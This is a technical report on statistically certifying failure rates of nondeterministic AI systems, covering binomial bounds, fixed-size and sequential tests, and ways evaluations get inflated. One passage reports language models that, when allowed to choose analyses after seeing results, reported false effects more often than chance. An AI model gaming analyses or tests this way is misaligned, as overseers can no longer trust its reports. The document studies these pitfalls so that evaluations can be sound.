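# Sequential testing for certifying the failure rate of a stochastic AI system on a fixed evaluation budget

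## What does it mean to certify a system that answers differently each time?

Statistical certification means running an AI system many times on test cases, counting its failures, and calculating from the count how often it could be failing. Systems built on large language models need this approach because their answers vary. The same system may refuse a dangerous request on the first run and comply on the second. Evaluators cannot try every input, and repeating an input may produce a different result, so they can certify only that the failure rate is below some figure, not that the system never fails. The certificate includes a stated chance that the same procedure would certify a system whose failure rate is above that figure.

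*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for writing certification tests, describes the usual steps. The evaluator draws independent prompts from a stated distribution, runs the system on each, counts the acceptable responses, and computes an interval for the true probability of an acceptable response at a chosen confidence level. Manufacturers use much the same logic when they inspect a sample to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, and part of the vocabulary below comes from them.

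### Why identical inputs give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder then picks one, often by a pseudo-random draw. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw ranges; at temperature 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates this source of variation from others unrelated to the draw. The program around the model may retrieve different documents or retry after a timeout, and a web page or database may return new content. Fixing the random seed controls only the draw. In an agent, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, one changed token can lead to a different search, a different code edit and a different outcome.

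Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He sampled 1,000 completions of a single prompt at that setting and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The completions differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition changes the last digits of the result, and that order depends partly on how many requests the server batches together. When two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one is chosen. With routines that fixed the order regardless of load, all 1,000 completions were identical, though in a separate speed test generation took 42 seconds instead of 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives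 the same account of batching, while *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines the reuse of cached computation from earlier prompts, which causes differences even when requests run one at a time.

An evaluator who controls the servers could therefore make a bare model's outputs repeatable. They would still need a failure rate, because users will send untested inputs, and some unknown share of those will fail.

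### What repeated runs have found

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent safety-related prompts to a small Google model, Gemma 3N E4B, 100 times each at every temperature. The model failed in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. These averages do not prove instability, since one prompt that fails all 100 times raises them as much as ten prompts that fail ten times each. The fuller version of the study, Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), provides better evidence. It compared four models' results from three runs per prompt with their results from many runs per prompt. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures under the heavier sampling.

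Running each prompt once gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of the average failure rate over those prompts, but it doesn't show which prompts fail occasionally. The conclusion in Broadwater's first version, that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk of failure, is therefore only partly right.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Each response was labeled as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. It changed for 5% to 12% even at temperature 0, though some of those changes came from the AI judge that assigned the labels rather than the model.

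Agents vary more visibly because their runs have more steps at which to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, repeating each configuration ten times. The score from a single pass through the problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that in 42% of the configurations they tested, a rerun could change whether the agent finished at all. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the same model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

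### The quantity under test

Since one run settles so little, the object of a test has to be a probability. A *trial* is one run of the system on one test case, with a grader marking the result as a success or a failure. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a trial on a case drawn from the stated distribution ends in failure. If case c turns up with probability w(c), and the system fails on it with probability q(c), then

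p = Σ w(c) · q(c), summed over all cases.

The failure rate p reflects both which case comes up and how the system happens to respond to it. A system that fails 1% of the time on every case has p = 1%, and so does one that always fails on one case in a hundred and never on the others. Trials on freshly drawn cases can't distinguish the two, but an attacker who found the bad cases could make the second system fail every time.

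The simplest statistics also require independent trials. Broadwater treats independence as a working approximation and warns that shared serving conditions can correlate the responses, which would make the stated uncertainty too small.

### Two rates and two errors

An evaluator has to fix two rates before testing. The *failure limit*, p0, is the rate at or above which the system must not pass. The *target rate*, p1, is a lower rate at which the system should usually pass. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes the same pair for factory goods: a defect level that the buyer finds unacceptable, and a lower one at which the producer wants a high probability of acceptance.

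A *false pass* means passing a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit. A *false fail* means withholding a pass from a system whose failure rate is at or below the target rate. The evaluator caps the probability of a false pass at alpha and the probability of a false fail at beta.

Setting the target just under the limit is impractical because the probability of passing changes smoothly with the failure rate p, so two systems with nearly equal failure rates have nearly equal chances of passing. In 1,000 trials, a system with a failure rate of 1.00% fails 10 times on average, and one with a rate of 0.99% fails 9.9 times. Any test of that length that passes the first system 5% of the time can pass the second at most about 5.3% of the time. To pass the second 90% of the time, a test of fixed size would need more than eight million trials, and this number grows without bound as the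 gap between the rates shrinks towards zero. The evaluator therefore has to leave a gap between the target and the limit, and accept that the test gives no firm guarantee for systems inside it. Such a system is acceptable, so passing it is not an error, but it may well not pass.

Different sources use alpha and beta for opposite errors. NIST uses alpha for the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good batch, and beta for the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad one. The usage here is the reverse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses both conventions. Its definition of a test ties alpha to failing an agent that meets the threshold and beta to passing one that falls short, but its theorem on the soundness of verdicts uses alpha to bound the false passes. (Its p is also a pass rate, not a failure rate.) With alpha at 5% and beta at 10%, a reader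 who mixes up the conventions doubles the permitted rate of false passes, so it is safer to check which error each number limits than to rely on the letter.

### Where the burden of proof lies

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be surprising if that hypothesis were true. In safety work, the null should be that the system is unsafe (p ≥ p0), so that certifying it requires evidence that it is safe.

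Suppose an evaluator starts instead from the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 1% and runs 20 trials at the 5% significance level. Rejecting that hypothesis takes at least two failures. A system that fails 5% of the time has fewer than two failures in 20 trials about 74% of the time, so it would usually pass. Passing also gets easier with fewer trials, and with no trials every system passes. Starting from the hypothesis that the system is unsafe gives the evaluator a reason to test more. A system at the 1% limit has an 82% chance of getting through 20 trials without a failure, so a clean record of that length is not enough to certify a system.

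*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) looked for harm from a restrictive policy on re-running coding agents' solutions. Its registered hypothesis was that at least 3% of the solutions would lose their verdict, but none of the 281 that could be evaluated did. This result did not support the hypothesis, but the paper states that it "gives no safety assurance". For one group of solutions, spread over 25 tasks, zero rejections were still consistent with a rejection rate of nearly 5%.

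*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) places the burden of proof on the claim of safety. It reports no false signals among 20 components and calculates an upper limit u on the false-signal rate. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false signals would be only 5%, so (1 − u)^20 = 0.05 and u = 13.9%. This was below the 20% tolerance set in advance, so the result counted as confirmation of safety, but it would not have met a tolerance of 1%.

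### Three verdicts and a running example

A *pass* means the trials have ruled out a failure rate at or above the limit, with a chance of error no greater than alpha. A *fail* means they have produced too many failures for a system at the target rate, again at the stated risk. If the budget ends before the evidence supports either, the verdict is *inconclusive*. In Bhardwaj's example, the required success rate is 85% and the observed rate is 90%. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 trials, and the agent passes after 200.

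A system with an inconclusive result is not certified, so for anyone waiting to deploy it, the result is equivalent to a fail. The developer learns something different, though, because the system might pass with more trials, whereas a failed system probably needs repair. When errors are counted, an inconclusive result for a good system is a false fail.

One set of numbers will serve as the example throughout:

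| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure limit | p0 | 1% |
| Target rate | p1 | 0.2% |
| Highest permitted chance of a false pass | alpha | 5% |
| Highest permitted chance of a false fail | beta | 10% |
| Budget | N | 1,000 trials |

Over the whole budget, a system at the limit fails 10 times on average and a system at the target fails twice. Those averages are far enough apart that the test could plausibly reach a verdict, but close enough that chance can affect it.

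The 5% is the procedure's maximum chance of certifying a system whose failure rate is at the limit, but it is easy to misread as the chance that a certified system is unsafe. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, 90 exactly at the limit and 10 at the target, and the test makes errors at the highest rates allowed, passing 5% of the bad systems and rejecting 10% of the good ones. On average it passes 4.5 bad systems and 9 good ones, so a third of the certificates go to bad systems. This share depends on the mix of candidates as well as on alpha, and would be much lower if more of the candidates were good.

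### What the certificate covers

A pass applies only to the system as tested. Bhardwaj defines an agent by its prompt, its tools, its model (including version and sampling settings) and the logic that connects them, so a change to any of these makes a different agent with its own failure rate. The differences can be large. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, the amount of information the user gave the agent affected results more than the size of the model did.

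The pass also applies only to the stated distribution of cases. Chaudhary and colleagues certify, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. The prompts came from an adversarial distribution, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the model leaks such information in ordinary office use. Running more trials cannot establish whether the tested cases resemble real ones.

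Finally, whether a system passes depends on the grader and its definition of failure, even if the grader makes no errors. Broadwater scored the same 9,000 responses from Gemma 3N E4B under several definitions. The failure rate was 5.4% when only harmful content counted as failure, and 19.5% when responses that never clearly refused a harmful request also counted. With a failure limit of 10%, the first definition would favour a pass and the second a fail.

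## How many trials does a test of fixed size need?

In a *fixed-size test*, the evaluator chooses the number of trials beforehand, runs them all, and reads the result once, at the end. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how many failures a system may have and still pass. Both numbers come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of failures in n independent trials of a system with failure rate p. (Correlated trials usually carry less information, so a test that uses them needs more.)

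### Passing only a clean record

The simplest design is the *zero-failure test*, which passes the system only if no trial fails. A system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Among the systems that must not pass, the one exactly at the limit has the best chance of a clean record, so it is enough to control the false passes there:

(1 − p0)^n ≤ alpha, which means n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p0).

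For a 1% limit and a 5% chance of a false pass, ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time gets through 298 trials without a failure 5.004% of the time, and 299 trials 4.954% of the time.

When p0 is small, ln(1 − p0) is close to −p0, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p0. This gives the *rule of three*, which says that after n trials without a failure, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If 300 trials produce no failures, the evaluator can claim a rate below 1%, and if the whole budget of 1,000 produces none, a rate below 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

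The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a one-sided test. They too start from the hypothesis that the system is unsafe, which the evaluator must reject based on k successes in n independent attempts. (A success for the model is a failure in this report's terms.) They applied the test to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

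Fifty attempts with no successes rule out only success rates above 5.8%, and a hundred rule out only rates above 3.0%.

A test can also be long enough to support a pass but still reject too many good systems. In the running example, a good system fails 0.2% of the time, so its chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure is 0.998^299, or 55%. The zero-failure test would therefore reject 45% of such systems, when the evaluator wanted to reject at most 10%. Running more trials under the same rule makes this worse, because each trial is another chance to fail. A system needs a failure rate of about 0.035%, one twenty-eighth of the limit, to pass the 299-trial test 90% of the time.

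### The exact upper bound

To pass a system that has failed once or twice, the evaluator needs to know what such a record rules out. The standard method is due to Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, who also published charts for planning the size of a sample. For k failures in n trials, the *Clopper-Pearson upper bound*, u, is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly alpha:

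Σ C(n, j) · u^j · (1 − u)^(n − j) = alpha, summed over j from 0 to k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials fail. If the true rate were above u, k or fewer failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator rules those rates out. The system passes if u is no higher than the limit. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − u)^n = alpha, which is the zero-failure test.

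Suppose a system fails twice in 500 trials. Its observed failure rate is 0.4%, well under the limit, but the bound is 1.25%, so it does not pass. The bound u is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so most statistical software can compute it. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use that form to certify control policies, trained by reinforcement learning, that they can observe only from outside.

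The bound u is reliable at any sample size. Since u rises with the number of failures, it can fall below the true rate only when the count is low. Let k be the highest count whose bound is below the true rate. If the true rate were equal to that bound, the probability of k or fewer failures would be exactly alpha. The true rate is higher, which makes k or fewer failures less likely, so the chance that u falls below the true rate is less than alpha. MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015), a set of course notes, gives the full proof for the two-sided interval.

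A two-sided 95% interval, as MIT defines it, leaves 2.5% for each end, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound. An evaluator who takes that upper end from a software package and compares it with the limit is running a stricter test than intended, one that needs 368 clean trials instead of 299. The evaluator can put the whole 5% at the upper end, provided they decide this before seeing the data and do it for every possible count. The notes give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. If an evaluator reports two-sided 99% intervals for 20 trials but moves the whole 1% to the upper end whenever the count is zero, the coverage can fall to 98.7%.

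### Allowing a few failures

For each number of permitted failures, there is a smallest number of trials that keeps the chance of a false pass at or below 5%. With the 1% limit, the figures are:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Highest observed rate that passes | Chance that a 0.2% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 86.7% |
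| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 913 | 0.44% | 96.2% |

All five tests protect equally well against certifying a bad system. The extra trials reduce the chance that a good system is denied a certificate, from 45% under the first test to 7% under the fourth. The running example allows at most a 10% chance, so it needs the fourth test, which permits up to 3 failures in 773 trials and fits the budget of 1,000.

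With this design the evaluator never has to return an inconclusive verdict. A system at the target rate would fail four or more times in 773 trials only 7.1% of the time, within the permitted 10%, so that result can count as a fail. But a single failure in the 299-trial test is weak evidence against a system, because good systems often produce one, so the fair verdict is inconclusive.

Systems with failure rates between the target and the limit have no such assurance. A system with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes the 773-trial test 46% of the time.

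Adding trials doesn't always help, because the number of permitted failures must be a whole number. At 900 trials the evaluator can still allow only 3 failures, and a good system has more chances to exceed that limit. It passes 89.1% of the time, which falls short of a requirement that the 773-trial test met. Using all 1,000 trials allows 4 failures, which raises the good system's pass rate to 94.8% and lowers the chance of a false pass to 2.9%. That improvement may justify the extra trials, but 773 are enough for an evaluator who only wants to meet the stated error rates.

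### Why the usual error bars fail near zero

Many published evaluations use a simpler interval, based on a normal approximation to the binomial. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no failures, p̂ is zero and so is the term after the ± sign. The interval shrinks to the single point zero, whether the evaluator ran one trial or a thousand. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a 20-question test of tool use, where some of the other intervals extend below 0 or above 1. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

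That shortfall looks small because the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Certification deals with rates close to one end, where the approximation does much worse. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the interval for exactly one failure has an upper end just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. Exactly one failure turns up about 15% of the time, so the coverage falls by that amount. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate then lie below it, which is the dangerous direction for a safety test.

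Suppose the evaluator in the running example uses a one-sided version of this interval, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, and passes the system if the upper end is below 1%. After 100 trials, a system passes only if it has never failed, but a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of doing that. After 300 trials, the rule also allows one failure, and the chance of a false pass is 20%, four times the intended 5%. After 1,000 trials, it is still 6.6%. The system would then fail 10 times on average, which meets one of the textbook conditions for using the approximation safely. Brown and colleagues collected such conditions and consider them defective.

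Statisticians disagree about what to use instead. Bowyer and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval overly conservative, meaning too wide, and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but its standard error is calculated at the rate under test rather than the observed rate, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when there are no failures. Brown and colleagues also recommend it for small samples. However, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals, such as Clopper-Pearson, because their coverage never falls below the stated level. It adds that an exact method is reasonable because the binomial often describes the data accurately.

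The exact bound seems the better choice for certification. The Wilson interval is designed to have about the right coverage on average, but a certificate has to limit the chance of passing a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. A one-sided Wilson bound would pass a system after 268 clean trials, and a system at the limit would complete that many without a failure 6.8% of the time. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues suggest, which starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, would pass a system after 298 clean trials, compared with 299 for the exact bound.

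The objection that the exact bound is conservative is also much weaker for a test of this kind. The bound is conservative because failures come in whole numbers, so the chance of a false pass at an arbitrary sample size is usually below the permitted 5%. An evaluator who can choose the number of trials can bring that chance very close to 5%. With 773 trials and 3 failures allowed, it is 4.999%.

### The cost of being close to the limit

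The 773 trials depend on the target being far below the limit. For other targets, a normal approximation is good enough for rough planning, though not for the verdict itself:

n ≈ [(1.645 · √(p0(1 − p0)) + 1.282 · √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]².

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to error rates of 5% and 10%. For the running example, the formula gives 763, close to the exact answer. With the limit kept at 1%, the cost rises steeply as the target approaches it:

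| Target rate | Gap to the limit | Approximate trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8 points | 760 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | 2,600 |
| 0.8% | 0.2 points | 19,000 |
| 0.9% | 0.1 points | 81,000 |

A test that allows no failures needs about 3/p0 trials, enough for a system at the limit p0 to fail three times on average. This is a large number when p0 is far below 1%. Distinguishing two similar failure rates is harder, because the observed rate scatters around the true one and the scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. The number of trials needed therefore grows as one over the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap takes about four times as many.

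Exact calculations in *CORE-RL* follow the same pattern. GS and colleagues set a 5% limit on the failure rate and a confidence of 90%, then calculate how many runs a policy needs for each number of observed failures. It needs 45 runs with no failures, 132 with 3, 306 with 10, and 2,275 with 100. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, so 2,275 runs are only just enough to show with 90% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

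One of their policies, for a simulated car, failed in 4.6% of 10,000 runs. They refused to certify it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, which was over the limit. They tested each policy under nine levels of noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold together, so they divided the permitted 10% error among the bounds (the Bonferroni correction). Had this been the only claim, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. The failure rate was so close to the limit that, even with 10,000 runs, changing the confidence level was enough to reverse the verdict.

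*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to recover from a failure partway through a task. The agent can retry the step, check its work or hand over to another agent, and the evaluator wants to certify which action succeeds most often. In controlled tests where the best action led by 40 percentage points, the paper's method certified it 40.5% of the time after 64 runs per action and 97.9% after 128. When the lead was 6 points, the method certified the best action less than 0.1% of the time, even after 512 runs per action.

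Xu and colleagues' rule certifies an action only if its observed lead exceeds a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. With three actions and a 5% error rate, the margin is 27 points after 128 runs per action, 14 points after 512, and 6 points after about 2,660. They put the typical difference in recovery experiments at 5 to 10 points, so most such experiments are far too small to certify a winner. Their pilot, with 12 failed tasks and 32 runs per action, produced one certificate, and none remained after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

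Their counts do not carry over directly to failure rates near zero. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any outcome with a fixed range but ignores how little the results vary when almost every trial succeeds. For a test with no failures and a 1% limit, it requires 14,979 trials, while the exact binomial calculation requires 299. An evaluator who is counting failures has no reason to run the extra trials.

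AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, thinks that arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous are good for models of low enough capability, but that confidence in them should decrease as test results approach the threshold for concern. Sampling error is one reason to agree, since a few hundred attempts can clear a model that never succeeds at a dangerous task, while a model that succeeds nearly as often as the threshold allows may need tens of thousands.

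The evaluator has to fix the size of the test before knowing how close the system's failure rate is to the limit. If the system fails 5% of the time, the fourth failure comes after about 80 trials on average, and the remaining 690 or so cannot change the verdict. GS and colleagues suggest saving trials by starting small and continuing only while the early results leave certification feasible. But the counts in their table, like those for the running example, are valid only for a size chosen in advance. An evaluator who runs 299 trials, sees one failure and continues to 473 has given a system at the limit two chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing above 5%.

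## What goes wrong when the results decide whether testing continues?

*Optional stopping* means using the results so far to decide whether to continue testing. It can raise the chance of a false pass, even though every trial is genuine and more data usually make a verdict more reliable. The 5% chance of a false pass applies when the evaluator fixes the number of trials beforehand and checks the results once. Each further check gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck, and because the evaluator stops at the first pass, no later trial can overturn it.

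### How the error grows with the number of looks

If every look used fresh data, ten looks at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Looks at a single growing sample share most of their data, so the error grows more slowly. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out how much more slowly in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for normally distributed measurements, and Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, gives some for yes-or-no outcomes:

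| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive, normal measurements | Chance of a false positive, yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | |
| 2 | 8% | |
| 5 | 14% | |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| No limit | 100% | |

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated the case of 100 looks and got 37.6%.

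The yes-or-no figures are lower because counts move in whole steps. When both outcomes are equally likely, even five identical results are not significant at the 5% level (two-sided), so the first five looks can't produce an error.

With no limit on the number of looks, the probability of error approaches 1 in both cases. Once a sample has grown a hundredfold, the early results make up only 1% of it, so the test is close to a fresh one with its own chance of error. An evaluator who never has to stop gets endless such chances, but each takes longer to arrive than the last because the sample must multiply again. This is why going from 100 looks to 1,000 adds only 16 percentage points to the probability of error.

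Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had analysed results while the trial was running, and of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. His remedy was to demand stronger evidence at each look, one of several corrections that later sections explain. (Some Bayesians deny that the number of looks should matter at all, which also gets a section of its own.)

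### Extending a test after a failure

Suppose the evaluator in the running example starts with the shortest test, which requires no failures in 299 trials, and the system fails once. A fixed-size test of 473 trials allows one failure, so the evaluator runs another 174. If a second failure occurs, they continue to 628 trials, where the fixed-size test allows two.

Under the combined procedure, a system at the 1% limit can pass in four ways:

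| Path to a pass | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in the first 299 trials | 0.99^299 | 4.95% |
| One in the first 299, none in the next 174 | 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^472 | 2.60% |
| Two in the first 299, none in the next 329 | 44,551 × 0.01² × 0.99^626 | 0.83% |
| One in the first 299, one in the next 174, none in the last 155 | 299 × 174 × 0.01² × 0.99^626 | 0.96% |

(There are 44,551 ways to choose which two of the first 299 trials fail.) Only one of these paths can happen, so their probabilities add up to 9.3%, nearly twice the permitted rate.

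If the evaluator had run all 628 trials and checked the result only once, at the end, the same system would have passed 5.0% of the time. Nearly half of the passes with repeated looks come from runs that passed at an earlier look but would have had three or more failures by trial 628.

A good system gains little in return, with an 89.2% chance of passing compared with 86.7% for the single test of 628 trials. The evaluator mainly gains speed, since a good system passes after 299 trials 55% of the time. A properly designed sequential test can offer some of that speed without the extra false passes.

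An evaluator who recalculated the exact upper bound after each of 1,000 trials would pass a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit 11.8% of the time, well below the 53% in Pocock's table for 1,000 looks. With so low a limit, only the looks at 299, 473, 628, 773 and 913 trials offer a new chance to pass, because the number of permitted failures goes up by one at each.

Ludbrook describes the laboratory version of this habit, in which researchers find that a result is not quite significant, do a few more experiments, and repeat until it is or they give up. He condemns it, but is more lenient towards researchers who finish a planned study, narrowly miss significance, and use the results to calculate a larger sample size. Their second analysis still needs a correction, although he reports an argument that it doesn't. In the running example, if an evaluator extends the test only once,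 from 299 trials to the calculated 473 whenever the first 299 contain one failure, a system at the limit still passes 7.6% of the time.

### Starting again until a batch is clean

It is worse to throw away the failed batch and start a new one. Suppose the evaluator runs 299 trials, sees a failure, blames bad luck, and runs another 299 on the unchanged system, counting only the new batch. The batches are independent, so the errors accumulate at the full rate. For a system at the limit, the chance of at least one clean batch in ten is

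1 − (1 − 0.0495)^10 = 39.8%.

If only the tenth batch is clean, the nine discarded batches will contain an average of about 28 failures in total, none of which would appear on the certificate.

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 trials can also make this mistake, even though ten full batches take 2,990. A batch cannot pass once it contains a failure, so the evaluator can abandon it at the first one and start counting again from zero. The system then passes if it gets through any 299 trials in a row without failing. At a failure rate of 1%, that happens within 1,000 trials 37% of the time.

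### Stopping and selection

Patra and Jha distinguish *monitoring* (when researchers examine the data and what makes them stop) from *selection* (which of several results they report). Either can invalidate an error rate, but they need different corrections. A stopping rule distorts the result of a single test by determining when it ends. Selection distorts the result even if every test runs to its planned length, because the evaluator reports only the most favourable one. Extending a run involves only stopping, choosing the best of ten finished runs involves only selection, and starting again until a batch is clean involves both. A test that allows for repeated looks does not correct for selection, so the evaluator also has to count all the candidates or test the chosen one on fresh data.

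AI evaluators have opportunities for both.

**Rerunning failed cases.** Programmers call a test *flaky* if it both passes and fails on the same code. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) describes an option to mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only if it fails three times in a row. This can be reasonable for ordinary software, because programmers who retry such a test are usually confident that their own code is deterministic and want to ignore brief outages in someone else's service (blog post *evals are not flaky tests*, 2025). With a language model, the variation is part of the system under test, a point Bhardwaj also makes about agents. If a change to a prompt cuts the success rate from 90% to 50%, a test that allows three tries will still pass 87.5% of the time.

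In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer whose agent tests gave mixed results on most runs admits to considering a rule that a test must pass "at least once in three tries" before a code change can go through. In the running example, that rule would record a failure only when all three attempts at a case failed. A system that fails 10% of the time on every case, ten times the limit, would then appear to fail 0.1% of the time and would pass the 773-trial test 99% of the time. The rule distorts the result less when failures are concentrated in a few cases that fail on every attempt. It measures the right quantity only if the deployed product also makes up to three attempts and can tell when one has failed.

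**Extending an inconclusive run.** Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that if a fixed-size comparison ends without a clear winner, adding trials and testing again is p-hacking and invalidates the guarantee. They write about robotics, where researchers often compare two control policies on only 10 to 60 trials each because someone has to reset the scene every time. Researchers who do the same in experiments on people often regard the extra participants as a legitimate way to make a study more sensitive, according to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*.

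**Trying successive checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, note that training pipelines often produce hundreds or thousands of candidate models. If a developer puts 100 checkpoints through the 299-trial test and all of them have failure rates exactly at the limit, about five will pass. Each checkpoint's chance of wrongly passing is still within the permitted 5%, but the developer will release one of the five that passed. The developer can avoid this by choosing one checkpoint and judging it only on new trials, or by dividing the permitted 5% among all the candidates.

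Developers normally repair a system after it fails, and it is reasonable to test the repaired version again. But if the repairs don't change the failure rate, ten rounds of repair and retesting give the same 40% chance of a false pass as ten batches on an unchanged system. A certificate should therefore state how many earlier versions failed.

**Choosing a prompt, grader or analysis after seeing the results.** *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured how often language models report false effects when they can choose an analysis this way. Eleven models each analysed 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They could try different statistical adjustments over ten rounds, seeing the estimate and p-value each time. Depending on the model, they reported an effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments, compared with an expected rate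 of 5%. When they had to fix each round's analysis before seeing that round's data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. When the researchers ran those same analyses on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The amount of data was fixed throughout, so the increase came from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, not from optional stopping.

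In a safety test, the choice of grader can matter much more than letting the results decide when to stop. Broadwater's definitions of failure gave very different failure rates on the same responses, so an evaluator who chooses a definition after seeing the scores may be able to determine the verdict.

**Discarding failures as infrastructure errors.** It seems fair to drop a trial that crashed because a server went down, since the crash reveals nothing about the system, but the system itself causes some crashes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that container errors caused as many as 6% of tasks in one setup to fail. Most of those errors were unrelated to the model's ability. Yet under the strictest memory limits, most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway, so dropping them would make the agent look better than it was. Terminal-Bench,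 the coding benchmark used in that study, has since adjusted its time and memory limits. In version 4.0, the remaining errors are largely refusals by the model and answers that exceeded the length limit, both of which a user would encounter.

Suppose a system fails in 1% of trials and half of those failures also crash the test environment. If the evaluator replaces every crashed trial with a new one, the apparent failure rate drops to about 0.5%, and the system passes the 773-trial test about 46% of the time.

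Common evaluation software makes this easy. A guide from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, shows evaluators how to leave runs with errors out of the log and rerun only those examples. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for its Inspect testing software, explains that trials with errors go unscored unless the evaluator asks for a score. It also warns that if a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, automatic retries will give those inputs extra chances to succeed. It advises evaluators to check whether the results of retried trials differ from the rest.

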